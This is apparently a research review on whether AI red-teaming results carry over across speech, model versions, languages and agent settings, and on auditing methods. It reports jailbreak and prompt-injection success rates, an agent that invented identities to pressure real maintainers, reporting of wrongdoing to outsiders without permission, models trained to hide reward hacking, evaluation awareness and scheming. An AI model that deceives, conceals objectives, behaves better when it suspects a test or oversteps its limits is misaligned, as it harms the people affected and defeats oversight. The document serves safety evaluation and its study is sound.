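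In speech, whether an answer is safe can depend on the speaker's voice. Wang and colleagues had a child's voice ask questions that would be fine from an adult, such as how to use a power drill. A safe answer had to account for the child's age, for example by suggesting an adult's help. GPT-4o-Audio never did so, and Gemini 3 Pro did in 39.5 percent of cases, although every model was reminded that the speaker and background might matter. When the researchers wrote "the speaker is a child" next to the typed question, the best text model responded safely 92.5 percent of the time. The leading speech models could usually identify a child's voice when asked directly, so they often failed to use information they had.

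Most of the voices were synthetic, which might have made the cues harder to recognise, but human listeners identified the child's voice in 98.5 percent of clips. When the team repeated four other tests with human recordings, average scores changed by only about three percentage points.

### What a text-only tester can say

If an exploit works in text, there is good reason to suspect it will also work in speech. If the product passes only a transcript to the model, the exploit should work whenever the transcription preserves it. If the model processes the sound directly, Chen's results make transfer likely for exploits that depend on meaning and less likely for those that depend on layout. The drop in success rate varied too much between models for a tester to predict the rate in speech from the rate in text. The case for transfer to images is weaker, because moving an instruction into a picture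 and adding a picture to a prompt had different effects on different models.

If testers find no break in text, they can conclude much less about images and speech. The result gives some reason to expect a current model to refuse the same openly harmful requests in speech, because refusals mostly carried over in Wang and colleagues' tests. It does not cover images optimised pixel by pixel, secrets spoken aloud, or harm that arises only from a combination of inputs. The tester should state that the result applies to typed input and list images and speech as untested, even if the developer uses the same language model for all three.

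If the tester has an hour to spare, they could use a speech program to read out the exploits that worked in text, and check that the model understood them. One success would show that the break carries over to speech. If one exploit failed in ten independent attempts, the 95 percent upper bound on its chance of success per attempt in speech would be 26 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Those failures would not show whether exploits designed for sound would work.

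## Whether a break carries over to other versions and settings

The system people use this month may differ from the one testers broke last month, because developers retrain models and adjust filters. Companies also connect the same model to different tools. Someone who reads about a break usually wants to know whether it works on a version or in a setting that the testers did not attack.

### What changes between versions

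Two versions of a system can differ in at least four ways, and any of these differences can remove a failure, leave it in place or create a new one.

Further training, which changes the model's weights, may teach the model to refuse a known exploit but can leave in place exploits that don't resemble the training examples. It can also create failures, because a model that gets better at following instructions may also get better at following an attacker's instructions.

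The developer or operator may also rewrite the system instructions, which the model receives before every conversation. The changes can stop an exploit by adding a rule, or give attackers something to imitate by adding an exception. If the exploit overrides the instructions altogether, rewording them may make no difference.

Developers can change a safeguard classifier without changing the model. For example, Anthropic's retrained classifier for Fable 5 was meant to block the technique in Amazon's report. If a developer later makes a classifier less sensitive to reduce false alarms, an old exploit may work again.

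Finally, providers make unannounced updates to their models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists safety, cost and infrastructure among the reasons. A provider can cut costs by serving a quantised copy of a model, which stores the weights less precisely. Rounding the weights can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, so the model could refuse a borderline request it used to comply with, or the reverse.

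### A jailbreak that worked on the next version

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its weights. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, describe how FAR.AI tested it in May 2026 through DeepSeek's own paid interface. They sent requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every request that they made directly. They then tried three attacks:

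| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak written for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2, unchanged | 100% | About 15 minutes | The user's message |
| A false claim of special authority | 99.6% | About 45 minutes | The user's message and the system instructions |
| Text inserted at the start of the model's own answer | 99.6% | About 150 minutes | Both of these and the opening of the answer |

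The old jailbreak was therefore the quickest of the three and needed the least access. Struppek and colleagues also found that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its skill in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers were likely to be useful to an attacker.

They do not give the number of requests or explain how they judged the answers. If 99.6 percent is a simple share of requests, there must have been at least 223 of them, because one failure in a smaller set would round to 99.5 percent or less. That is enough to show that the jailbreak worked on nearly all requests of this kind, but not how often exploits in general carry over from one DeepSeek version to the next, since only one of the three exploits came from the earlier model.

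The result shows that a new version number doesn't mean a developer has fixed a published exploit. Even if DeepSeek fixed it later, the company could not update the copies of its open-weight model already on other people's computers.

### Exploits that weaken after an update

Updates sometimes defeat an exploit, as Anthropic says Fable 5's new classifier did. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) measured an older example in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June 2023 versions of the two models behind ChatGPT. They wrote 100 sensitive questions that the models should not answer directly, and asked each one both plainly and inside a popular jailbreak from the internet. People labelled all the answers.

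| Model | Plain questions answered, March / June | Questions answered with the jailbreak, March / June |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21% / 5% | 78% / 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% / 8% | 100% / 96% |

Over three months, the number of questions on which the jailbreak worked fell by more than half on GPT-4, to 31. It barely fell on GPT-3.5, although OpenAI offered both models under the ChatGPT name. GPT-3.5 also became slightly more likely to answer questions asked without the jailbreak, while becoming slightly more resistant to the jailbreak itself, so neither change could have been predicted from the other.

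Chen, Zaharia and Zou think OpenAI probably added a stronger layer of safety to GPT-4, but their other results suggest another possible cause. GPT-4 followed 99.5 percent of instructions to answer in a particular format when tested in March, and 0.5 percent in June. The jailbreak told the model to play an amoral character, so a model that followed instructions less reliably might have dropped the role without being any better at recognising harm.

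A model may also learn to recognise the jailbreak instead of the harmful request inside it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tested many systems with and without jailbreaks, found that jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08 to 18.65 percent on average. It warns that developers may increasingly configure systems to refuse prompts with known features of jailbreaks. That would narrow the gap between the two results without making the system more resistant to new jailbreaks. A tester can check for this by putting a harmless request inside the old jailbreak. If the updated system refuses that too, it is probably reacting to the jailbreak's form.

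### Changes that nobody announces

Chen, Zaharia and Zou could compare versions because OpenAI kept dated copies of both available. Often no dated copy is available, and users do not know that anything has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes an inexpensive way to detect changes. Some providers return the probability of each possible next token along with the text. The researchers requested a single token every hour from 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, and looked for shifts in these probabilities. In a little over four months, they identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 15 percent of the total.

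All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models. Although the weights of these models are public, a company that hosts one can still change how it runs. When the researchers asked two hosting companies, Lambda and Nebius AI, about suspected changes, neither would share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The high share of open-weight models may partly reflect which endpoints return probabilities.

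*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* avoids that restriction with a method that needs only the text of the answers. The method searches for "border inputs", where even a tiny change to the model greatly alters the mix of answers, and sends them repeatedly. The researchers ran it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. Neither method shows whether a detected change made the model easier or harder to break. A hosting company could use either one to decide when to repeat its safety tests, which would cost too much to run every hour.

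### Newer versions can be weaker

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an automated attacker to run matched attacks on three Anthropic models. Resistance improved markedly from Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but Fable 5.1, a minor update, lost most of the gain. Opus 4.8 was weakest on operational and technical requests, Fable 5 on requests for information, and Fable 5.1 on requests where persuasion helped. A developer who used Fable 5's breaks to decide where to test Fable 5.1 would therefore have focused on the wrong kind of request.

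FAR.AI's tests show less change between versions. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the paper behind its ranking, reports no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and there was none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol either. The two sets of results are compatible, because under FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold two versions can both score zero even if individual attacks succeed far more often on one of them. Whether a new version looks safer, weaker or unchanged can therefore depend on how large a failure must be to count.

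### The same request in another form

The same version of a system can also respond differently when only the form of a request changes. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) defines a property that would let testers carry results from one form to another. Suppose a rule M pairs each input x with an input M(x) that means the same, such as its Welsh translation. A system is "M-link safe" if a safe response to either member of a pair guarantees a safe response to the other. If a system had this property for translation into Welsh, testers would not need to repeat their English tests in Welsh. A single pair in which the system refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Welsh shows that the system lacks the property.

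They tested the property by giving models the same disguised harmful requests in one message or spread over several. The requests also specified whether the answer should be in a simple cipher, Welsh or Tamil. On average, 21.0 percent of the attacks succeeded in one message and 24.1 percent over several, which suggests that the form hardly matters. The results for individual models are very different:

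| Model | Cipher, one / several messages | Welsh, one / several | Tamil, one / several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 26% / 40% | 84% / 72% | 33% / 36% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10% / 21% | 11% / 8% | 36% / 10% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48% / 43% | 48% / 14% | 12% / 8% |
| GPT-4 preview | 42% / 48% | 58% / 4% | 19% / 3% |

Spreading the request over several messages made attacks on GPT-4 slightly more successful when they asked for the answer in cipher, but nearly eliminated their success when they asked for it in Welsh. Even when the single-message and multi-message versions have similar overall success rates, different attacks can succeed in each. Of the attacks that broke Claude 3 Opus, 41.7 percent worked only over several messages, 8.3 percent worked only in a single message, and half worked both ways.

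Translating the requests themselves had equally uneven effects. In plain text, GPT-4o gave at least a partly harmful answer to 10 percent of English requests, 24 percent of Welsh ones and 8 percent of Tamil ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 2 percent of the English requests and none of the others. A low rate in Welsh or Tamil may reflect poor comprehension rather than refusal. Broomfield and colleagues found that, across the models, only 45 percent of text instructions in these two languages were properly understood, so a model that knew the languages better might have answered more of them.

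These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but each form probably still needs to be tested separately. Wang and colleagues argue that models trained to resist jailbreaks in a single message remain highly vulnerable to attacks spread over several messages, partly because a longer conversation gives an attacker more room to shape the model's behaviour. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) also questions the common practice of reporting one attack success rate from a model's default operating state, although it covers only a limited number of other states.

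One of Broomfield's experiments helps explain the differences between forms. The team had GPT-4o rewrite each input as a plain English instruction, and blocked the original if the model would refuse the rewritten version. On two attacks that hid requests in images, this reduced the success rate from 44 to 6 percent, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 13 to 17 percent. So the model could already recognise most of these requests as harmful once they were in a familiar form.

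### Separating a real change from chance

If a tester sends a request once in English and once in Welsh, and the model refuses one and answers the other, the difference may be only random variation. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) scored ten answers to each jailbreak prompt in a set for harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores included both a 0 and a 1. For about a quarter of the prompts, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.75 apart.

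The remedy is to rerun the same prompts on the same model and measure how much the results vary. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did this for a set of opinion questions. Between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, 27 percent of the answers changed. When they ran each version twice, 2.8 percent of the March answers and 7.0 percent of the June answers differed. Chance could explain at most about a quarter of the change between versions, and the update probably caused the rest. The same comparison would work for translations or rewordings, and it matters most when the tester has only a few prompts.

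### A competition to attack agents

Giving a model tools changes what an attacker can do to it and what happens if the attack succeeds. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan held in March and April 2025, with UK AISI among the sponsors. Nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 leading models for a share of $171,800. Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent simulated tools, a set of rules and something it must not do. In one, an agent acting as a medical clerk had to keep other patients' records private.

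The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of them (about 3.4 percent) succeeded. The published success rate is 12.7 percent because it counts user sessions, in which people could try more than once. Every model broke its rules at least once in every scenario. An automated judge first decided whether an attempt had succeeded, and experts could review appeals.

Attackers could talk to the agent directly or use indirect prompt injection, such as through a web page the agent reads. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7 percent of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1 percent. The gap was widest for forbidden actions (4.2 versus 36.8 percent). Participants chose their own methods and not every scenario allowed both, so the comparison was not controlled. Even so, someone who tested these models only by chatting with them would have learned little about how they behave when they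 read a hostile document.

The researchers replayed successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten a more resistant model tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. A break in a more resistant model is therefore better evidence about a weaker model than the reverse. The researchers suggest that models share underlying vulnerabilities, and the paper on shared representations also attributes transfer to similarities in how models represent their inputs.

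Most of the successful attacks were tailored to one model and one scenario, but others could be reused by changing only the task. One such template worked in 58 percent of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33 percent on Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers also selected 4,700 of the strongest attacks as a benchmark, taking up to five for each pairing of model and scenario. With one attack per scenario, the tested models broke their rules in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios, and with ten, most models did so in nearly all of them. These attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition. The rates are high partly because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model.

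Larger and more capable models were not consistently harder to break. The differences between developers have since become very large. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that the cost of finding a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold among four leading models under identical conditions, with a minimum of about $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The 2025 transfer rates therefore don't justify assuming that an exploit for Grok 4.5 will work on Fable 5.

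### Failures in 10 of 122 runs

An agent can also do something seriously wrong when nobody is attacking it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 evaluation in which seven models did hacking exercises on simulated networks, over 122 runs. AISI counted 19 actions that agents took against real people or organisations on the internet, across 10 of the runs.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent people messages and files meant to get them to run malicious code. AISI found no resulting harm.

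The agents' task was to solve the exercise, for example by finding a protected piece of data. They were not asked to deceive anyone or attack real targets, but they were also not told to avoid manipulating people or using the internet in this way. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' hacking classifiers to measure the most the models could do. In a number of runs, a mistake in the task prompt also implied that the exercise could not be solved within its intended limits. This mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, which also occurred in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

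The behaviour was concentrated in one model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | Below about 7% (upper bound) |

Mythos 5 failed in 21 percent of runs, so a tester who ran it once would have had a 79 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Repeating the test revealed this kind of failure and gave some idea of how often it happens.

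The intervals are too narrow, however, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent. AISI tested the models in a configuration that the public cannot use, and it says that it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

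### When a model infers that it is being tested

Part of that uncertainty comes from evaluation awareness, where a model infers that it is being tested and so behaves differently. The Mythos 5 agent considered whether it was being tested in its written reasoning and, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, wrote, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real." Yet it apparently then treated the project's developers as part of the exercise. The technical report, which Willison quotes, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, and AISI describes its analysis so far as mixed.

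The Mythos 5 case shows how a test could overstate the danger a model poses in ordinary use. An agent that takes its targets for fictional characters may do things to them that it would not do to people it believed were real. People usually worry about the opposite error, where a model behaves better when it detects a test and so looks safer than it is.

Suppose a model fails at a rate f_T when it takes a situation for a test and f_R when it takes it for real. If it takes a share a of the test runs for tests, the testers will on average measure a failure rate of

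a·f_T + (1 − a)·f_R.

A model's failure rate can differ between tests and ordinary use because it suspects a test more often in one than in the other. For example, a model might recognise 90 percent of tests as tests and mistake 5 percent of ordinary situations for tests. If it never fails when it suspects a test and fails 10 percent of the time otherwise, its failure rate is 1 percent in testing and 9.5 percent in ordinary use. If it instead fails 20 percent of the time when it suspects a test and 1 percent otherwise, the rates are 18.1 percent and just under 2 percent.

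More runs would not correct either error, because they only make the estimate of the measured rate more precise. If a were 100 percent, no number of runs would give any information about f_R. To correct the errors, the testers would need to know a, b and how much the model's behaviour depends on its inference. Written reasoning gives some evidence about a, but a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. The 122 runs include examples of such reasoning, but the testers cannot use them to correct the 21 percent because they do not give a value for any of these quantities.

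A break still proves that the system can fail under the test's conditions, whatever the model inferred about them. Evaluation awareness casts doubt on the measured break rate and on tests that found no break.

### What to retest after a change

| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Model version or training | Every known exploit, first unchanged and then reworded, followed by a new search, since the weak points may have moved |
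| Safeguard classifier | Known exploits in new forms, and harmless requests that resemble them |
| Language or form of the request | The same requests in each language, in one message and over several, with a check that the model understood them |
| System instructions | Requests covered by the new rules and exceptions, and exploits that try to override instructions |
| Tools or sources of data | Hidden instructions in each new source, misuse of each new tool, and long tasks repeated from a clean start |
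| Nothing announced, but a change suspected | A small fixed set of prompts, repeated often enough to tell a change from chance, then the full tests if the results have shifted |

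## Methods that show more than an attack does

Rerunning an old attack on a new version of a model shows whether that attack still works. Testers need methods that start from the behaviour they want to study to learn how often the model misbehaves without the attack, or why it misbehaves. They can have another AI system run hundreds of scenarios and score the results, or they can study or alter the model's internal workings. They can also plant a known fault in a model and count how many auditors find it.

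### Audits with a planted fault

Planted-fault audits are positive controls in which researchers train a fault into a model and then ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues set this task for human teams. Their model had learned reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how its work is scored instead of doing the work well, and they had also trained it to conceal this objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective, so one team missed a serious fault that was certainly there. If all teams had the same chance of success, the 95 percent interval for that chance runs from 19 to 99 percent, so four teams are far too few to estimate how often other teams would miss the fault.

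Human auditors cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and gave it 56 models, four for each of 14 planted behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another was giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

All the models started from Llama 3.3 70B. Half learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it. Because many then admitted the behaviour when asked, the researchers trained them not to. Some learned only from examples of evasive answers, while for others the training also penalised answers that revealed the behaviour.

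The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. Another AI model counted the audit as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The auditor audited every model 16 times with each set of tools.

| What the auditor could use | Audits that found the fault |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a helper model that wrote many openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
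| Chat, and summaries of earlier automated audits | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a version of the target pushed internally towards honesty | 22.3% |

The auditor sometimes performed worse when it had more information. When it read summaries of earlier audits, it questioned the target only about a third as often, and in half of those runs it pursued ideas from the summaries. Pushing a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it did not have, which led the auditor to follow false leads.

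How the researchers planted and concealed the fault mattered as much as the tools. Across all tools, the auditor succeeded an average of 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest type of model, which was trained only on documents and evasive answers. It averaged 22.2 percent on the hardest type, which was trained on conversations and penalized for revealing answers. On that type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

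The averages also hide large differences between faults. Using chat alone, the auditor identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17 of 64. If the auditor never raised false alarms, failing to find the first fault would divide the odds that a model has it by 16, while failing to find the second would divide its odds by only about 1.4. A positive control with one fault is therefore a poor guide to how well the same auditor would find another.

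Real audits may have lower success rates than these, because an auditor who did not know the answer would have to investigate all ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow training can leave traces that make a planted fault easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. But a more capable auditor with more time might do better.

### Access to the model's interior

Testers with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, so Dijkstra's remark applies to their tests. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors should also have white-box access, which lets them inspect the model's weights and internal activity and retrain it.

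Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tell users what they want to hear about politics. An auditor with black-box access can compare its answers to liberal and conservative users, but only in conversations the auditor thinks to try. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier to work out a user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model may lack the information it would need to treat those users differently. This would be evidence about conversations nobody has tried, although the classifier might also fail because it was too weak to find the information. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect.

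White-box access also lets auditors test the parts of a system separately. In the Fable 5 case, they could have checked whether the classifier had mislabelled Amazon's request and how the underlying model would have responded without the classifier.

Casper and colleagues also recommend "outside-the-box" access, which includes documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. An auditor who knows what the developer has already tested can test for other problems. If the people who rated a model's answers during training came from a narrow group, the auditor can look for biases that group might have passed on. Developers worry that auditors could leak their models. To reduce that risk, developers could let auditors run analyses remotely without copying the weights, or invite them to work on site, as nuclear inspectors do.

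*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the necessary minimum. It argues that black-box results reflect how the system would behave in practice, whereas an experiment on an altered model tests a system that nobody uses. This is compatible with the position of Casper and colleagues, who want white-box access in addition to queries.

AuditBench's results qualify the case for white-box access. On the easiest models, five tools that read or changed the target's internal activity raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models that had been penalised for revealing answers, the same tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. The best black-box tools did better overall, so although white-box access makes more kinds of test possible, it does not guarantee a better audit. However, those black-box tools offered more than an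 ordinary chat window does. One let the auditor choose the opening words of the model's answer, which some commercial interfaces do not allow.

### Altering a model to predict failures

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether altering a model could reveal failures that attacks through the input had not yet found. This is similar to how engineers often test a bridge or a building under more load than they expect it to carry.

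In their main experiment, Che and colleagues used 65 versions of Llama 3 8B from which developers had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge, a process called unlearning. The versions came from eight unlearning methods, most of which supplied versions from eight stages of training. The researchers attacked every version in 11 ways and measured how many multiple-choice biology questions it then answered correctly. Five attacks worked through the input, including automated searches for effective text and a human-written prompt. The other six altered the model by shifting its internal activity, deleting some of its weights, or training it briefly on harmless text or biology papers.

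The table gives the share of correct answers for the original model and for the best version from four of the unlearning methods. Guessing would score about 25 percent.

| Unlearning method | Before any attack | After the best input attack | After the best alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
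| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester who used only input attacks on the second model would have seen scores close to chance and might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Brief retraining brought nearly all of it back. The last method resisted alteration best, but the resulting model struggled to write fluently, so its resistance has little practical value.

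Che and colleagues tested whether the results of altering a model predict how well input attacks work on it, using all 65 versions. On 64 of them, the better of two kinds of retraining on biology papers recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack. They also tried a confidential attack from UK AISI that most of the team had never seen. Retraining matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 versions, so it usually gave a cautious estimate of what an unfamiliar input attack could achieve.

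An estimate can be cautious without being accurate. In Che and colleagues' results, the success rates of the input attacks correlated strongly with one another, at 0.78 to 0.97, but generally less strongly with those of the alterations. They also used the results of four attacks to predict the success rate of the most successful input attack. Their predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.77 when all four were input attacks and at 0.83 when the four included alterations. Including alterations did not consistently improve predictions of the average success rate of input attacks. Alterations seem to help mainly with predicting the worst case, which matters most to someone worried about a jailbreak that nobody has invented yet.

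All 65 models came from one small model, and versions from the same unlearning method resemble one another, so the number of independent comparisons is closer to eight. An alteration's success on the original questions was also only a weak guide to the results on a different biology test, from UK AISI. The team also tried nine models built from Llama 3 8B, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. They found no clear correlation between the success of alterations and that of input attacks, though nine models are too few to rule one out. Retraining still beat the best input attack on eight of the nine, and the exception was a model that its makers had trained to comply with any request.

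If a model's weights are public, anyone can retrain it, so a test that alters the model reproduces a real attack. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of such tests and also measures how useful the model remains afterwards, since an attack that ruins the model is less dangerous. If the weights are private, a successful alteration shows that the knowledge is still in the model, but not that any prompt can get it out.

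### Automated audits that score tendencies

An attacker tries to make a model fail, whereas developers often want to know how readily it behaves in a certain way across many situations. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a free tool for exploring this. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, called a seed instruction. In one, the model advises hospital doctors and discovers that administrators will shut down systems that recommend expensive treatments. The model can also switch off the monitoring. An auditor model plays the people involved, makes up the files and tool results, and can rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript for up to 36 characteristics, such as deception of the user.

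In its first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 target models. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which produced 2,775 scores for each target on each characteristic. Those 2,775 scores came from only 555 conversations based on the same 111 situations, so they are far from independent.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures one chosen behaviour in four stages. Models study a description of the behaviour, invent scenarios that might bring it out, and act out each scenario with the target. A judge then scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The elicitation rate is the share of conversations that score at least 7. This rate does not measure how often the behaviour occurs unprompted, because the model acting out the scenario keeps trying until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.

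Gupta and colleagues checked the judge against human labels for 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Other judges agreed less well. The sample is small, and a judge can rank transcripts correctly while scoring them all too high, which would push more conversations over the threshold of 7. However, Opus and the human judges agreed most consistently on very low and very high scores, so most errors should affect borderline cases.

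Anthropic compared different judges for Petri. When a judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation between 0.75 and 0.85. As a judge, GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as better behaved than other judges did. Anthropic advises researchers to read a sample of transcripts themselves before relying on the scores.

Gupta and colleagues also tested Bloom on planted behaviours. They wrote instructions that gave models ten unusual habits, and Bloom distinguished nine of the altered models from the originals. The exception was self-promotion, which the original model already showed about as often. But the result depended on which model ran the conversations. For a habit of becoming more and more enthusiastic, the altered model scored on average only about 1 point higher than the original when GPT-5 ran them, compared with about 6 points when the other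 models did.

Even with a perfect judge, the results would depend on the choice of scenarios. Suppose a model deceives people in 40 percent of scenarios where it has made a mistake and in 1 percent of all others. If mistakes feature in a tenth of the scenarios, its overall rate is 4.9 percent. If they feature in half, it is 20.5 percent. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which expanded the set to 181 seed instructions, calls the share of scenarios that could bring out a given behaviour "largely arbitrary". Anthropic therefore recommends comparing models instead of relying on absolute scores. This helps, but a second model that deceives people 10 percent of the time in every scenario would look worse than the first if mistakes feature in a tenth of the scenarios, and better if they feature in half.

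Invented scenarios can also look artificial. Anthropic found that Petri's auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in real chats. Petri 2.0 added a filter for implausible behaviour by the auditor and rewrote many of the situations, which together reduced signs of evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3 percent. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but this may not mean that they behave better. Anthropic's reading of the transcripts suggests that some models had missed the opportunity to misbehave, because it now came later and among more ordinary material.

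*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) takes a different approach to realism by starting each audit with a real transcript of harmless coding work. According to its survey of related methods, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 describes audits that start with selected sessions from inside the company. A real opening removes many signs of a test, but the auditor still has to invent what follows, and the audit can cover only the kinds of work for which transcripts exist.

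*ANCHOR* (2026) reports that audits using existing auditor models underestimate risk, because the auditors either refuse to play people seeking to cause catastrophic harm or fail to get harmful results. Its own auditors play malicious users to test agents on cases drawn from real harms.

Developers can use the same tools to check repairs. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used Petri with one seed instruction for each type of failure and told the auditor to invent a new scenario every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge, so an error in how it interpreted a behaviour could affect both the scenarios and the scores. As the judge, it scored the worst moment in each conversation, so a longer conversation had more chances to get a bad score.

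### Which claims each method supports

| Method | What testers need | What they get | Claim it best supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted-fault audit | A model with a known fault, and auditors who do not know it | The share of audits that find the fault | How often the auditors would miss a fault like this one | Real faults may be harder or easier to find |
| Study of the interior | Weights and internal activity | Evidence of what information the model holds and uses | Cause, and sometimes the absence of a failure | The tools are unreliable and need skilled interpretation |
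| Altering the model | Permission to change the weights or internal activity | Abilities that safety training had suppressed | Existence of an ability, and a cautious estimate of the worst case | The intact model may never show the ability |
| Petri | Descriptions of many situations | Transcripts and scores for many behaviours | Existence and range | Situations nobody describes remain untested |
| Bloom | A description of one behaviour | The share of generated scenarios that bring it out | Rate, for those scenarios | The rate changes with the scenarios and the models that run them |

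Using the methods in sequence makes up for some of these weaknesses. Gupta and colleagues suggest exploring with Petri first, then using Bloom to measure how common a discovered behaviour is. Neither tool directly measures why a model behaves as it does, but researchers can investigate causes by changing one feature of a scenario at a time.

Anthropic studied whistleblowing by varying the scenario. In some Petri scenarios, a model working inside an invented company found evidence of wrongdoing and reported it to outsiders without permission. The researchers then replaced the wrongdoing with something harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean, and told the model that it was harmless. Models reported this less often, but some still did. Anthropic concluded that they were responding partly to a familiar kind of story, in which a hidden memo usually means a crime. A single transcript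 of a model reporting a crime would not have revealed this, because the report would have looked like moral concern.

### From bad behaviour to motive

The hardest cause to establish is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers would reject and deliberately undermines their safety measures. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* argues that searching for bad behaviour might reveal that a model is scheming but is unlikely to show that it isn't.

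Redwood Research imagines a developer who wants a test that blocks 95 percent of scheming models and only 10 percent of others. A model that is not scheming would be 0.90/0.05 = 18 times as likely to pass as one that is, close to the factor of 20 that Redwood Research asks for. If the developer initially put the chance of scheming at 20 percent, a pass would reduce it to about 1.4 percent. Redwood Research thinks red-teaming might achieve a factor of 2, which would leave the chance at 11 percent. These factors are the author's judgement, not measurements.

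The estimate is low partly because a capable schemer could behave well whenever a situation might be a test. It could also deliberately misbehave so rarely that tests would probably miss it, while heavy use would still give it many chances to cause harm.

Searching harder does not solve the problem, because a strong enough search would probably make both scheming and honest models misbehave. Honest models also make strange mistakes, so if a model writes code with an obvious security hole, the testers may be unable to tell whether it did so deliberately.

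Redwood Research concedes that a careless schemer might take an obvious opportunity to escape, and that a coordinated series of incriminating actions would be strong evidence of scheming. It also concedes that a strategy of misbehaving only rarely fails if the model will have few chances to cause a catastrophe. But incriminating actions can still leave the motive unclear, as the Mythos 5 agent's did in AISI's July 2026 evaluation.

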